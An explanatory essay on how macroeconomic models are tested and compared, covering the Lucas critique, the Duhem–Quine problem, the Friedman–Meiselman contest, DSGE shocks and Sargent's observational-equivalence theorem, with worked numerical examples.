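# Testing and ranking macroeconomic models, and why rival models survive

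## What macroeconomic models are and what it would mean to test one

A macroeconomic model is a set of equations meant to describe a whole economy, including its output, employment, inflation and interest rates. Central banks use such models to forecast and to compare policies, and academic economists use them to argue about what causes recessions. Several kinds are in use at once. They imply different answers to questions as basic as whether a central bank should try to soften a recession, although their builders work from much the same published statistics.

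Every model contains variables, parameters and shocks. Take a single equation in which household spending this quarter equals a constant, plus 0.6 times household income, plus a shock. Spending and income are the variables, the quantities that move. The 0.6 is a parameter, a number the model holds fixed. The shock is an unpredicted disturbance that the model takes as given, and it covers everything other than income that moved spending. An economist who calls this equation structural is making the strong claim that the 0.6 describes behaviour that would stay the same if policy changed. The reduced form of a structural model is the set of statistical relations it implies among the observed variables, without the behavioural explanation.

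### The main families

Large systems of Keynesian equations came first. They follow John Maynard Keynes's idea that total spending drives output in the short run. Jan Tinbergen built a model of the Netherlands in 1936, and researchers at the Cowles Commission in Chicago then settled the method. The modeller writes separate equations for consumption, investment, wages and so on, chooses the explanatory variables in each by theory or judgement, estimates the parameters from past data, and solves all the equations together. According to the Richmond Fed's *Computer Models at the Fed*, the economist Irma Adelman and the physicist Frank Adelman programmed Lawrence Klein and Arthur Goldberger's 25-equation model of this type onto an early IBM machine in the late 1950s. The Federal Reserve's staff began using a much larger one in 1970. Its successor, FRB/US, has about 380 equations and has been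 in use since 1996.

Academic economists had largely abandoned the approach by then. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so equations estimated under the old policy stop holding. Sims's *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980) attacked the models' identification. A parameter or causal effect is identified if unlimited data could single out its value. To separate the demand for coffee from its supply, for example, an economist needs something that shifts one but not the other. A frost in Brazil cuts supply, but it may also shift American demand if people who read about it stockpile coffee before the price rises. The big models relied on many assumptions that a variable affected one equation but not another, and Sims called the resulting identification "incredible".

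Sims's alternative was the vector autoregression, or VAR, a statistical model that uses little economic theory and predicts each of several series from the past values of all of them. Sims's example had six variables. With four quarterly lags, a VAR of that size has 144 lag coefficients to estimate.

Real business cycle (RBC) models followed in 1982, with work by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. They were the first dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms optimise, random shocks hit the economy, and markets are solved jointly over time. Households in such a model usually have rational expectations, meaning they can be wrong about the future but cannot forecast better with the information they have. In an RBC model, changes in productivity drive booms and recessions, and money matters little. RBC economists concluded that much of a typical recession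 is an efficient response to events, and that policies to stabilise the economy mostly do harm. The Minneapolis Fed's *Modern Macroeconomic Models as Tools for Economic Policy* (2010) attributes part of that conclusion to limited computing power. With the computers of the 1980s, most researchers could solve only models whose outcomes maximise social welfare, and in such models every government intervention is undesirable by construction.

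New Keynesian models keep the optimising households and the shocks, and add prices or wages that adjust slowly. If a central bank injects money while most shops have yet to change their prices, people buy more and firms produce more, so monetary policy affects output until prices catch up. Many central banks adopted models of this family in the 2000s, usually alongside their older ones. The Federal Reserve System uses FRB/US, DSGE models and VARs side by side.

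### A model in three equations

The small New Keynesian model that *Teaching intermediate macroeconomics using the 3-equation model* treats as the base of modern monetary macroeconomics has one equation for demand, one for inflation and one for the central bank. Galí (2015), in *The Basic New Keynesian Model*, derives the demand equation from households' saving decisions:

ỹₜ = Eₜỹₜ₊₁ − (1/σ)(iₜ − Eₜπₜ₊₁ − rⁿₜ)

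Here ỹ is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds the level it would reach if prices were fully flexible. The interest rate is i, inflation is π, and Eₜ marks an expectation that people hold in quarter t. The natural rate rⁿ is the interest rate, net of expected inflation, that is consistent with a gap of zero, and it shifts with productivity and households' patience. When the interest rate net of expected inflation rises above the natural rate, households postpone spending and output falls. This response is weaker when σ is larger.

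Inflation follows a Phillips curve, which is a relation between inflation, expected inflation and slack in the economy. The name comes from A. W. Phillips, who in 1958 compared wage growth with unemployment in Britain from 1861 to 1957. The New Keynesian version is

πₜ = βEₜπₜ₊₁ + κỹₜ

Firms that can change a price now may have to keep the new one for some time, so they set it with future inflation in mind, and expected inflation affects inflation today. The slope κ is the extra inflation that comes with a one-percentage-point rise in the output gap.

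The central bank follows a rule:

iₜ = ρ + aπₜ + bŷₜ + vₜ

Here ρ is the interest rate in normal times, ŷ is output relative to its long-run level, a and b measure how strongly the bank reacts, and v is a policy shock, a movement in the rate that the rule does not account for.

Galí sets σ at 1, β at 0.99, a at 1.5 and b at 0.125, and assumes that three-quarters of firms keep their prices unchanged each quarter, so a price lasts a year on average. Together with Galí's other values, this makes κ about 0.17. Suppose the bank sets its rate one percentage point (at an annual rate) above the rule for a single quarter. Everyone expects normal conditions next quarter, so the expectation terms drop out and the three equations reduce to one, in which the output gap equals −v/(σ + b + κa). Output falls 0.18 percent below its flexible-price level, and annualised inflation falls by 0.12 points. The interest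 rate rises by only 0.72 points, because the rule lowers it when inflation and output fall. A variable's path after a single shock like this is called its impulse response.

The result depends heavily on the share of firms that reprice each quarter. If half do, so that a price lasts six months on average, κ rises to about 1.0, and the same shock lowers output by only 0.09 percent and inflation by 0.38 points. If all do, output does not respond at all, as in an RBC model. Two economists who agree on every equation but assume different repricing rates can therefore differ by a factor of three on how much a rate rise lowers inflation.

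They may not agree on the equations either. In an essay excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, Olivier Blanchard called at least the demand and price equations "badly flawed", partly because of the foresight the demand equation attributes to households.

### The Lucas critique

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made the 1976 argument with several examples, one of them an older sort of Phillips curve in which output rises above normal only when prices rise more than sellers expected. Suppose inflation has fluctuated around 2 percent for decades, everyone expects 2 percent, and each point of surprise inflation adds half a percent to output. An econometrician who plots output against inflation finds a steady relationship in which one more point of inflation goes with half a percent more output. The government treats this as a lasting trade-off and raises average inflation to 6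 percent, expecting output to stay 2 percent above normal permanently. Sellers come to expect 6 percent, the surprises average out to zero again, and output goes back to where it was.

The econometrician made no statistical mistake. The line described the past correctly and would have continued to do so under the old policy. More data from the old regime would have made the estimate more precise without improving the advice. Lucas concluded that economists can evaluate a policy rule only if people understand it, and that economists must work out how behaviour depends on the rule. This makes DSGE models appealing, because their builders start from things that a central bank presumably cannot alter, such as people's preferences and firms' technology.

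Ray Fair of Yale, one of the few academics still working with large traditional models, told the Richmond Fed that the logic of Lucas's argument is fine but the effects may be small next to other errors. They were large in at least one case Lucas gave, an investment tax credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one. A calculation that treats each credit as permanent understates the effect on firms' desired capital by a factor of about 4.5, because firms hurry to invest while the credit lasts. That figure assumes that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a somewhat smaller one with realistic delays.

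Deriving a parameter from optimising behaviour also does not guarantee that it will stay constant. In Galí's model, the share of firms that reprice each quarter is fixed. But firms have obvious reasons to reprice more often when inflation is 10 percent than when it is 2 percent, and if they do, κ changes with policy too.

### Four questions about a model

Economists who say that the evidence favours some model may be answering any of four questions: whether the model is false, whether it fits past data better than a rival, whether it forecasts better, and whether it gives better answers about policy. The answers can differ for a single model, as they do for the econometrician's line in Lucas's example. The line is false because it leaves out expectations, but it fits past data about as well as anything could, and it forecasts well as long as inflation keeps its old average. Its answer to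 the one policy question that the government asked was wrong by 2 percent of output every year.

It takes little or no data to see that a macroeconomic model is false. Galí's basic model, for example, has no capital accumulation, no foreign trade and a single representative household, so it plainly doesn't match the US economy. Such a model is misspecified, meaning that it is false in some respect whatever values its parameters take. *Some comments on the role of econometrics in economic theory* (1996), from the Chicago Fed, starts from the premise that all models are false and predicts that practising macroeconomists will ignore any econometrics devoted to testing whether models are true. On this view, they need a way to judge whether a model is useful for a particular question. A statistician can still ask the narrower question of whether the distance between model and data is larger than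 chance would explain.

Fit measures how well models do relative to one another, so a false model can rank first. The ranking also depends on which data economists choose for the models to fit. One model may track inflation closely but miss investment while its rival does the opposite, and their ranking then depends on how much weight each series gets. Some economists calibrate a model instead of running a full comparison. They set its parameters from outside evidence or a few chosen facts and then judge its simulations.

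A forecasting contest uses data that did not exist when the modeller made the forecast, so it is harder to win by tailoring a model to the past. A model can still do well if the patterns it relies on happen to persist. Lucas accepted that the big models of the 1970s forecast well over short horizons, but denied that this was any evidence about their policy simulations.

Policy questions call for a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened under a different policy. Nobody can check the answer directly, because we observe only what happened under the policy actually chosen. Economists disagree about whether a model that fails on the other counts can still be useful for answering policy questions. Lucas held that simulations with the large models could in principle provide no useful information about alternative policies. Sims thought the models' identification was worthless but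 accepted that they did useful forecasting and policy work. After studying four central banks, Sims (2002) reported that the large models still played an important part in policy decisions, although they did not forecast better and had lost their statistical foundations. Blanchard (2018) would keep five kinds of general equilibrium model for different purposes rather than look for a single best one: a common core, plus models for foundational theory, for policy, for forecasting, and "toy" models.

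### One history, a few hundred quarters

There is a shortage of evidence on each of these questions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) starts in the first quarter of 1947 and had reached the second quarter of 2026 by late July. That gives 318 quarterly observations for the United States, one of the best-documented economies in the world.

That number overstates how much information the data contain, because neighbouring quarters resemble each other and few episodes are informative. The United States has had about a dozen recessions since 1947. Between 1982 and 2007 it had only two, both small, and the Minneapolis Fed essay suggests that this is why macroeconomists felt able to ignore their models' crude treatment of banks until the financial crisis. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026)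 shows annualised growth ranging from −28 to 34.9 percent, with an average of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 4.5. Both extremes occurred in consecutive quarters of 2020, during the pandemic. A modeller has to decide whether to treat them as information about the ordinary economy or exclude them, and no statistical rule settles that choice.

Older data come from a different economy. Lucas noticed that forecasters rarely used the annual figures for 1929 to 1946 even as a check, although their own theory implied that such extreme years should do the most to make the estimates precise. Institutions have kept changing since the war. The United States had a fixed exchange rate until the early 1970s and no official inflation target until 2012, so the a and b in the central bank's rule probably changed too. Adding other countries provides more observations, but those countries have different institutions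 and experienced many of the same worldwide shocks.

The figures also change. An archived version of the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* states output in 1987 dollars, while the 2026 version restates the whole series, back to 1947, in chained 2017 dollars. Someone studying the 1974 recession now is therefore working with different numbers from someone who studied it in the early 1990s. The models change too. *Real-Time Model Uncertainty in the United States* (2005) examines 30 versions of FRB/US from 1996 to 2003 alone, which the Federal Reserve had archived after its policy meetings.

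The amount of data needed to estimate a macroeconomic model reliably depends on the model. *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (2022) describes fitting a DSGE model to data simulated from that same model, so the model was exactly right by design. Even with centuries of simulated data, the parameter estimates were very poor and the forecasts failed. The paper concludes that reliable estimates would take at least thousands of years of data from an economy that never changes its character. A model with fewer free parameters would need less, but the American record covers less than eighty years.

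In other sciences, a researcher with too few observations can often run an experiment. Macroeconomists can't sensibly give half a country a different interest rate to see what happens. When a central bank raises its rate, it is usually responding to the same conditions whose effects an economist would want to hold constant. Macroeconomists can freely run experiments inside a model, but the results are only as reliable as the model.

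## Falsification: why a failed prediction rarely refutes a model

Many of macroeconomic models' predictions about the actual economy fail, but economists seldom drop a model when that happens. Part of the reason is a point of logic that philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the point about physics in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to knowledge in general in 1951.

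The central claim of the New Keynesian model is that a higher interest rate lowers output and inflation because prices adjust slowly. To get a forecast from this claim, an economist must also assume that official statistics measure inflation and the output gap properly, that no oil shortage or tax change occurs in the same year, and that households and firms expect a particular path of future rates. If the central bank then raises its rate and inflation goes up, the claim or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but the failed forecast is not enough to tell which. An economist can therefore keep the claim and blame an oil shortage without making a logical error.

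Economists who estimated vector autoregressions (VARs) often found that prices rose for a while after an unexpected increase in the interest rate. Few concluded that tight money causes inflation. Sims suggested in 1992 that central banks raise rates when they expect inflation, based on information the VARs left out, such as commodity prices. Adding commodity prices reduced this rise in prices but did not always eliminate it.

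The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that scientists routinely work this way. In his view, a research programme has a hard core, which its members agree not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when predictions fail. For DSGE modellers, the core is that households and firms optimise and that markets have to be solved jointly. The belt includes the list of shocks, the rule for how firms change their prices and the choice of data.

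Lakatos thought this could be legitimate. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and assumed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. They also assumed an unseen planet when Mercury strayed, but nobody ever found one, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually accounted for the orbit. In Lakatos's terms, a research programme progresses if its repairs lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerates if the repairs only absorb failures after the event. An economist who blames a failed prediction on an oil shortage therefore still needs evidence that the shortage happened.

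### Tinbergen's tests and Keynes's objections

Economists ran into the problem in their first large attempt to test macroeconomic theories against data. In the 1930s the League of Nations asked Gottfried Haberler to survey the theories of booms and slumps, and then asked Tinbergen to test them. Tinbergen's two volumes appeared in 1939. The first used multiple regression, which estimates how much each of several variables contributes to another, to explain investment in several countries. He found that profits explained most of the fluctuations and interest rates very little.

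Tinbergen claimed that a statistical test could not prove a theory right, but could show that it was wrong, or at least incomplete, by turning up facts it did not cover. Keynes reviewed the first volume in the *Economic Journal* that September and doubted even this. A regression gives each cause its proper weight only if the economist has supplied a complete list of causes. Interest rates, for instance, tend to be high in booms, when businesses are confident. If nobody has measured confidence, the regression links high rates with high investment and understates how much the rates deter it. Tinbergen's small estimate could therefore mean that interest rates matter little or that the equation omits a cause.

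Keynes similarly objected that the investigator chooses the time lags and the trend, and that the method assumes effects are proportional to their causes and the economy stays the same over the whole period. He thought Tinbergen should have checked the last assumption by splitting the sample. Tinbergen answered, in essence, that omitted influences do little harm if they are minor or unrelated to the included ones. That is correct, but the investigator must then also assume that the omitted influences meet one of these conditions.

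In a second comment, in 1940, Keynes recalled the legend that seventy translators of the Bible into Greek worked in separate rooms and produced identical texts. He asked whether seventy statisticians working separately with the same data would also get identical results.

### Money against autonomous spending

Economists came close to running that experiment in the 1960s, with four teams. Milton Friedman and David Meiselman began it in 1963 by comparing two simple theories of total spending. On the quantity theory, spending follows the stock of money. On the Keynesian theory it follows autonomous spending, the part that does not depend on current income, such as business investment. Households then spend some of the income that this creates, which multiplies the effect. Friedman and Meiselman reduced each theory to one equation:

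C = a + vM

C = b + kA

C is consumption, M is currency plus bank deposits, and A is autonomous spending. They put consumption on the left instead of total income because income includes A, which would correlate with itself. They tested which equation better fitted American data from 1897 to 1958.

Tavlas (2022), in *The Long and Unfinished Road to Friedman and Meiselman*, counts 215 equations in Friedman and Meiselman's study. Over the whole period, money accounted for 97 percent of the variation in consumption, while autonomous spending accounted for 57 percent. In quarterly data from 1945 to 1958, the figures were 97 and 26 percent. Friedman and Meiselman called the results "strikingly one-sided". Autonomous spending did better in one annual subperiod, 1929 to 1939, but dropping 1929 reversed that result.

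All of this depended on what went into A. Friedman and Meiselman counted net private investment, the government's deficit and the trade balance. They tried to choose the components by a statistical rule, not by theory. To decide whether durable goods such as cars belonged with investment, for example, they checked whether the two added together correlated more closely with the rest of consumption than either did alone. Whitmore's 1969 dissertation, *Empirical Testing of the Friedman-Meiselman Hypothesis*, showed algebraically that the rule does not work, because two items can be perfect substitutes and still fail it. The rule also gave mixed results for the government budget, and Friedman and Meiselman chose the deficit, which "seemed the least bad".

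Their critics thought it a bad choice because tax receipts rise with income. Suppose that government spending is fixed and households decide to spend $10 billion more. Income and tax receipts rise and the deficit shrinks, so A falls as C rises. Even if the Keynesian theory were exactly true, the data would therefore show too weak a link between the two, or even a negative one. Albert Ando and Franco Modigliani made this argument in 1965. They added that the test was biased in favor of the quantity theory, because banks create more deposits when incomes rise, so some of the close fit between money and consumption reflects the effect of spending on money.

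In 1964 Donald Hester replaced the deficit with all government purchases, and net investment with gross investment excluding inventories. In 1965 Michael DePrano and Thomas Mayer also preferred gross investment, because they considered estimates of depreciation poor. Ando and Modigliani went through the national accounts item by item to find the parts that did not respond to current income. The table gives the share of the variation in consumption that each variable accounts for. The figures for money and for Friedman and Meiselman's own A are the squares of their published correlations. The others come from Whitmore, who refitted the critics' definitions to revised data.

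| Period | Money | A: Friedman and Meiselman | A: Hester | A: DePrano and Mayer | A: Ando and Modigliani |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–39 | 0.832 | 0.878 | 0.959 | 0.948 | 0.901 |
| 1933–38 | 0.982 | 0.874 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| 1938–53 | 0.918 | 0.158 | 0.699 | 0.594 | 0.752 |
| 1939–48 | 0.927 | 0.030 | 0.312 | 0.241 | 0.440 |
| 1948–57 | 0.980 | 0.558 | 0.949 | 0.906 | 0.966 |

From 1933 to 1938, money beats Friedman and Meiselman's measure but loses to all three of the critics' measures. From 1948 to 1957, it leads Friedman and Meiselman's measure by 42 points and the critics' measures by only 1 to 7. Money beats every measure comfortably only in the two periods that include the war.

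Whether the war years belong in the test is another auxiliary question. Ando and Modigliani argued that rationing and patriotic saving had held consumption down for reasons outside both theories. Leaving out 1942 to 1946 raised the share that Friedman and Meiselman's own A explained between 1929 and 1958 from 49 to 92 percent, while money's share rose from 94 to 98. Friedman and Meiselman replied that their peacetime subperiods gave the same answer as the rest. They also objected that the critics had discarded three decades of data before 1929 and had changed the definition of A without changing the left side of the equation to match. DePrano and Mayer concluded that outside the war the two theories did about equally well.

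Hester made the most damaging criticism, which was that both theories imply that money and consumption move closely together, so a high correlation between them could not refute either. Larger models did not help much. Whitmore re-estimated two of Lawrence Klein's models and found that government spending had the stronger effect in one. In the other, the answer depended on how one defined money and on whether one counted immediate or cumulative effects.

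The contest went on for another decade in a different form. McCallum (1984) recounts in *Monetary versus Fiscal Policy Effects* that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published an equation in 1968 relating changes in national income to current and past changes in money and the government budget. They estimated that money had a strong effect and that the budget's total effect was about zero. In 1977 Benjamin Friedman added data for 1970 to 1976, and the estimated effect of government spending became clearly positive. The next year Keith Carlson re-estimated the equation using growth rates instead of absolute changes, and the effect disappeared again.

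Modigliani and Ando tested the St. Louis method by fitting its equation to artificial data from a large Keynesian model whose true multipliers they knew. The equation underestimated the effect of the budget and overestimated the effect of money. The method can therefore produce a monetarist result from Keynesian data, though this does not prove that the St. Louis estimates for the actual economy were wrong.

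Robert Solow and Alan Blinder had by then called the original contest "essentially pointless", but it had some influence. McCallum judged that by 1984 most publishing macroeconomists held views that would have looked extremely monetarist in 1965. *The relative stability of monetary velocity and the investment multiplier* (1990) repeated Friedman and Meiselman's test on data for 1959 to 1986 and again found money the more stable influence. Yet the three-equation New Keynesian model contains no money stock, because its central bank sets an interest rate, and neither side of the 1963 contest would see the model as a victory.

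### Unobserved shocks

Modern DSGE models fix their definitions in one consistent set of accounts, so there is less room for disputes over definitions. Modellers have more freedom with the shocks.

Macroeconomic models need several shocks to fit the data. Suppose interest-rate surprises were the only shocks in Galí's basic model. Output and inflation would then always move together in a fixed ratio, with annualised inflation about 0.7 points above normal for each percentage point of output gap. A single quarter with high inflation and low output would reduce the model's probability to zero, and the 1970s had many such quarters. Economists usually solve this by adding a shock to the Phillips curve, so that inflation can rise for reasons unconnected with the output gap. A model fitted to seven data series needs at least seven sources of randomness, either shocks or measurement errors.

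When a model has as many shocks as data series, an economist can almost always find a sequence of shocks that reproduces the historical record exactly. A failed prediction then shows up as a large shock in that quarter. The model can still fail, because the modeller also assumes that the shocks are unrelated to one another and follow simple patterns over time. But these are auxiliary assumptions, which the modeller can easily relax without giving up the core theory.

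Changes in productivity, which drive RBC models, can at least be measured independently, as the growth of output minus the growth of inputs. Even this measure assumes that recorded inputs match the inputs actually used. Suppose that in a recession output falls by 3 percent and recorded hours and machinery fall by 1 percent. Measured productivity then falls by 2 percent. But if firms kept idle staff on the payroll and the inputs actually used also fell by 3 percent, productivity did not change and the recession had some other cause.

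In *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016), Paul Romer, an economist at New York University, mocks the practice. He renames productivity "phlogiston", after the substance with which chemists once explained fire. He calls the random shock to prices a "gremlin", the shock to wages a "troll", and the shock to investors' appetite for risk "aether". The modellers assume that nobody can measure these forces directly, with the possible exception of productivity. Romer's main example is the Smets–Wouters model, an influential DSGE model that fits seven American series with seven shocks and attributes only a small part of the movement in output and inflation to monetary policy shocks.

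That last finding is weaker evidence for Romer's case than it looks. If the central bank mostly follows its rule, departures from it will explain little of what happens, even in a model where the rule itself matters a great deal. In the Smets–Wouters model, an unexpected rise in interest rates does reduce output for a time.

Romer also argues that modellers must make many assumptions before they can estimate anything. In a system of seven variables in which each may affect every other, there are 49 coefficients to find, and the averages of the data supply only seven equations. The other 42 must come from assumptions, which Romer calls "facts with unknown truth value", and allowing expectations to matter raises their number to 91. Romer invented data on wages and hours worked and estimated the demand for labour twice, once assuming that the supply of labour does not respond to the wage and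 once assuming that the supply line passes through the origin. The two estimates differed, so at least one of the assumptions was false, but the data could not be used to tell which. Romer's count applies to a general system, and the equations of a DSGE model tie many coefficients together, which reduces the number of unknowns. But those ties come from theory, so they are assumptions too, and harder for a reader to spot.

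In 2009 V. V. Chari, Patrick Kehoe and Ellen McGrattan argued that four of the seven shocks in the Smets–Wouters model lacked a clear meaning. The worst case was the shock to wages, which could represent either unions pushing wages above the efficient level or people wanting more leisure. The central bank should resist the resulting fall in employment if unions caused it, but accept it if people wanted to work less. The model treated the two alike, so it could fit the data well and still be no use for deciding policy.

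Defenders reply that every statistical model has residuals, and that in a DSGE model each one belongs to a particular equation, so a run of large wage shocks shows the modeller which equation is failing. Jordi Galí, Frank Smets and Raf Wouters also addressed the wage shocks directly in 2011 by adding unemployment to the data. Workers who want more leisure leave the labour force, while workers priced out of jobs count as unemployed, so the added series helps to separate the two explanations. The wage shocks became much smaller once the model also contained shocks to people's willingness to work. Romer cites this as proof of how flexible imaginary forces are. In Lakatos's terms the repair looks better, because it brought in new evidence that could have gone against it, although nobody observes the new shock directly.

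### Rejecting every model

Some economists tried to test modern models strictly. In an interview published in 2005, Thomas Sargent, who helped bring rational expectations into macroeconomics, recalled the early enthusiasm for likelihood ratio tests. These tests compare how probable the data are under a theory with how probable they are under a looser statistical model. After about five years, Sargent said, Lucas and Prescott both complained that "those tests were rejecting too many good models".

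A slightly false theory is more likely to fail a statistical test when there is more data, even though the theory is no more false. Suppose a theory places ten restrictions on an equation for forecasting inflation, and these are slightly false, making the typical forecast error 2 percent larger. The test statistic is the number of quarters times the logarithm of the ratio between the two error variances, and the theory fails at the usual 5 percent level if the statistic exceeds 18.3. With 100 quarters of data, the statistic averages about 14, and the theory usually survives. With 318 quarters, the length of the American record, it averages about 22.5, and the theory usually fails. With 1,000 quarters, it averages about 49, and the theory has almost no chance of surviving.

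A sharp test with enough data rejects every macroeconomic model, and a rejection does not distinguish a model whose forecasts are 2 percent worse from one that gets the direction of an effect wrong. Modellers can fairly ignore such a test when choosing between models, but they have less reason to ignore all other evidence on the same ground. Romer complains that "all models are false" has become a "universal hand-wave" for dismissing any inconvenient fact, and Sargent's anecdote does not explain how Lucas and Prescott knew that the rejected models were good. A modeller who discounts a rejection should say which failures would count against the model.

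### When a refutation bites

How much a failed prediction should count against a theory depends mainly on how much independent support the auxiliary assumptions have. Suppose an economist thinks a theory is 70 percent likely to be true and its auxiliary assumptions are 60 percent likely, independently of each other. Together they guarantee some prediction, and if either is false, the prediction has an even chance of failing. If it fails, the economist's confidence in the theory should drop from 70 percent to 48 by Bayes' rule. If the auxiliary assumptions had been 95 percent likely, it should drop to 10 percent. With the assumptions at 60 percent, an economist who was initially 95 percent sure of the theory should still be 88 percent sure after the failure.

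The best evidence therefore comes from episodes where economists can check the auxiliary assumptions from outside the model. Paul Romer's example is the disinflation under Paul Volcker, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979. The Fed's interest rate, net of inflation, rose from roughly zero to about 5 percent. Unemployment rose from 6.3 to 7.8 percent in one recession and from 7.2 to 10.8 percent in the next, and inflation fell sharply. Someone who thinks monetary policy is unimportant could argue that the rate was responding to something else that caused the recessions, but the Fed's records provide a way to check. In 1989, Christina Romer and David Romer (no relation to Paul Romer) studied the Fed's internal discussions and found that officials had expected the new procedures to push up the rate and dampen inflation.

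A single episode gives no standard error, as Romer concedes, and other shocks complicate this one. Oil prices had surged in 1979, and the government imposed credit controls in the spring of 1980, so the second recession is better evidence than the first. Still, the Volcker episode makes it hard to maintain that monetary policy has no effect on output. The core of the RBC programme nevertheless survived, because its followers could add slow-moving prices and keep the rest. Others, such as Lucas, narrowed the claim. He wrote in 2013 that monetary factors had not been a major source of instability in the postwar United States, but accepted that they had been in 1929 to 1933 and again after 2008.

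The idea of a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment fared worse. In 1962 the United States had 5.5 percent unemployment and about 1 percent inflation. In 1971 it had 5.9 percent unemployment and more than 4 percent inflation. By 1975 both rates were above 8 percent. A defender could blame the 1973 oil crisis for the 1975 figures but not for those from 1971. Friedman and Edmund Phelps had also predicted in the late 1960s that the relationship would shift once people came to expect inflation, so economists already had a rival theory that had predicted the result. Keynesians responded by adding expected inflation to their Phillips curves, a large change to the theory that the next disinflation could test. Few episodes since have tested rival predictions as clearly, though the American disinflation after 2022 came close.

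## Observational equivalence: different models that predict the same data

Some rival theories make the same predictions, unlike those that disagreed about inflation and unemployment in the 1970s. Two models are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of the observed data, and therefore the same averages, variances and correlations, including correlations between one quarter and another. No amount of data on those variables would then show which model is right, even if they imply opposite policies.

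Two values of a parameter in the same model can also imply the same data, in which case the parameter is not identified. Galí's value of about 0.17 for κ, the slope of the Phillips curve, assumes that one in four firms changes its price each quarter and that a firm loses 9 percent of its sales if it charges 1 percent more than its competitors. But κ is also about 0.17 if one in three firms changes its price and the firm loses 21 percent of its sales, because firms with such price-sensitive customers change their prices by smaller amounts. Both versions imply the same behaviour of output, inflation and interest rates, so an economist needs other evidence, such as profit margins, to tell them apart. In the model, firms that lose 9 percent of their sales charge 12.5 percent more than the cost of an extra unit, while firms that lose 21 percent charge only 5 percent more.

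A lack of data is a different problem from a lack of identification. An estimate from a short sample is imprecise, but it improves as the sample grows, and quadrupling the observations roughly halves the error. If a parameter is not identified, more data never improves its estimate. Weak identification lies in between. If one version of a model implied a slope of 0.170 and another 0.172, economists could tell them apart with enough data, but not with the 318 quarters available for the United States. The usual margins of error can also be badly wrong in such cases, because their formulas assume that the sample is informative.

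### The Solow–Tobin test

Economists met the problem when they tried to test the natural-rate hypothesis, which holds that only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment. In 1967, Robert Solow and James Tobin independently proposed a test that related unemployment to current and expected inflation. The hypothesis implied that expected inflation should have no effect. Expected inflation was not observed, so they assumed that people form it as a weighted sum of past inflation rates. Sargent's *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* explained what was wrong with this.

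In one imaginary economy, the hypothesis is true, so only unexpected inflation affects unemployment, and each point of it lowers unemployment by one point. People expect inflation to be 0.3 times last quarter's rate. Unemployment therefore falls by 1 point for each point of current inflation and rises by 0.3 points for each point of last quarter's inflation. In a second economy, unexpected inflation has the same effect, but each point of expected inflation also lowers unemployment by 0.7 points, so the hypothesis is false. People there expect inflation to stay at last quarter's rate. The effects of current and past inflation on unemployment are again −1 and 0.3.

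Solow and Tobin chose between these cases by assuming that the weights on past inflation add up to one. They reasoned that people would eventually expect all of a permanent rise in inflation. Sargent objected that past rises had never been permanent. If only 30 percent of a rise in inflation usually lasts into the next quarter, sensible people will expect 30 percent of it, and the test will reject the natural rate hypothesis even if it is true. Solow and Robert Gordon both ran the test and rejected the hypothesis, although Gordon's estimates moved towards it as more postwar data came in.

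### Sargent's theorem

Rational expectations let economists stop assuming that the weights add up to one. They could instead estimate how inflation had actually behaved and assume that people forecast accordingly. Sargent ran tests of this kind too, but in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics* (1975, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1976), he proved that an ambiguity remains even if everyone forecasts rationally.

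A small version of the theorem needs two models of how money affects output. In model A, only unexpected money matters:

yₜ = λyₜ₋₁ + a(mₜ − Eₜ₋₁mₜ) + uₜ

Here y is output and m is the money stock, both as percentage deviations from trend, and u is a shock. Eₜ₋₁mₜ is the money stock that people expected a quarter earlier. The central bank follows the rule

mₜ = gmₜ₋₁ + eₜ

in which a fraction g of any deviation lasts into the next quarter, and e is a surprise. People know the rule, so they expect gmₜ₋₁. Substituting this into model A gives

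yₜ = λyₜ₋₁ + amₜ − agmₜ₋₁ + uₜ

In model B, all money matters, whether or not anyone expected it:

yₜ = λyₜ₋₁ + b₀mₜ + b₁mₜ₋₁ + uₜ

If a is 0.5 and g is 0.8, the coefficients in model A are 0.5 on current money and −0.4 on last quarter's. An economist who fits model B to the same data will estimate b₀ as 0.5 and b₁ as −0.4. Suppose money was 10 percent above trend last quarter and is 9 percent above it now. People expected 8 percent (0.8 × 10), so in model A the surprise of 1 percentage point raises output by 0.5 percent. Model B gives 0.5 × 9 − 0.4 × 10, which is also 0.5. The two models fit equally well in every quarter and leave the same shock unexplained.

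Models A and B predict different effects of policy. Suppose λ is 0.7, so that booms and slumps fade slowly, and the central bank adds a clause to its rule that cuts money by 1.4 percent for each percent that output was above trend in the previous quarter. In model B, this exactly cancels the part of a boom that would have carried over, and the variance of output falls by almost half. In model A, people expect the cut, so it has no effect on output.

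Only a change in the policy rule separates the models. If the central bank lets g fall to 0.2, model A predicts that the coefficient on last quarter's money will change to −0.10, because people now expect much less of a deviation to last. Model B predicts that it will stay at −0.40. If money then falls from 10 percent above trend to 3 percent above it, model A predicts that output will be 0.5 percent higher, because people expected money to be only 2 percent above trend, while model B predicts that output will be 2.5 percent lower.

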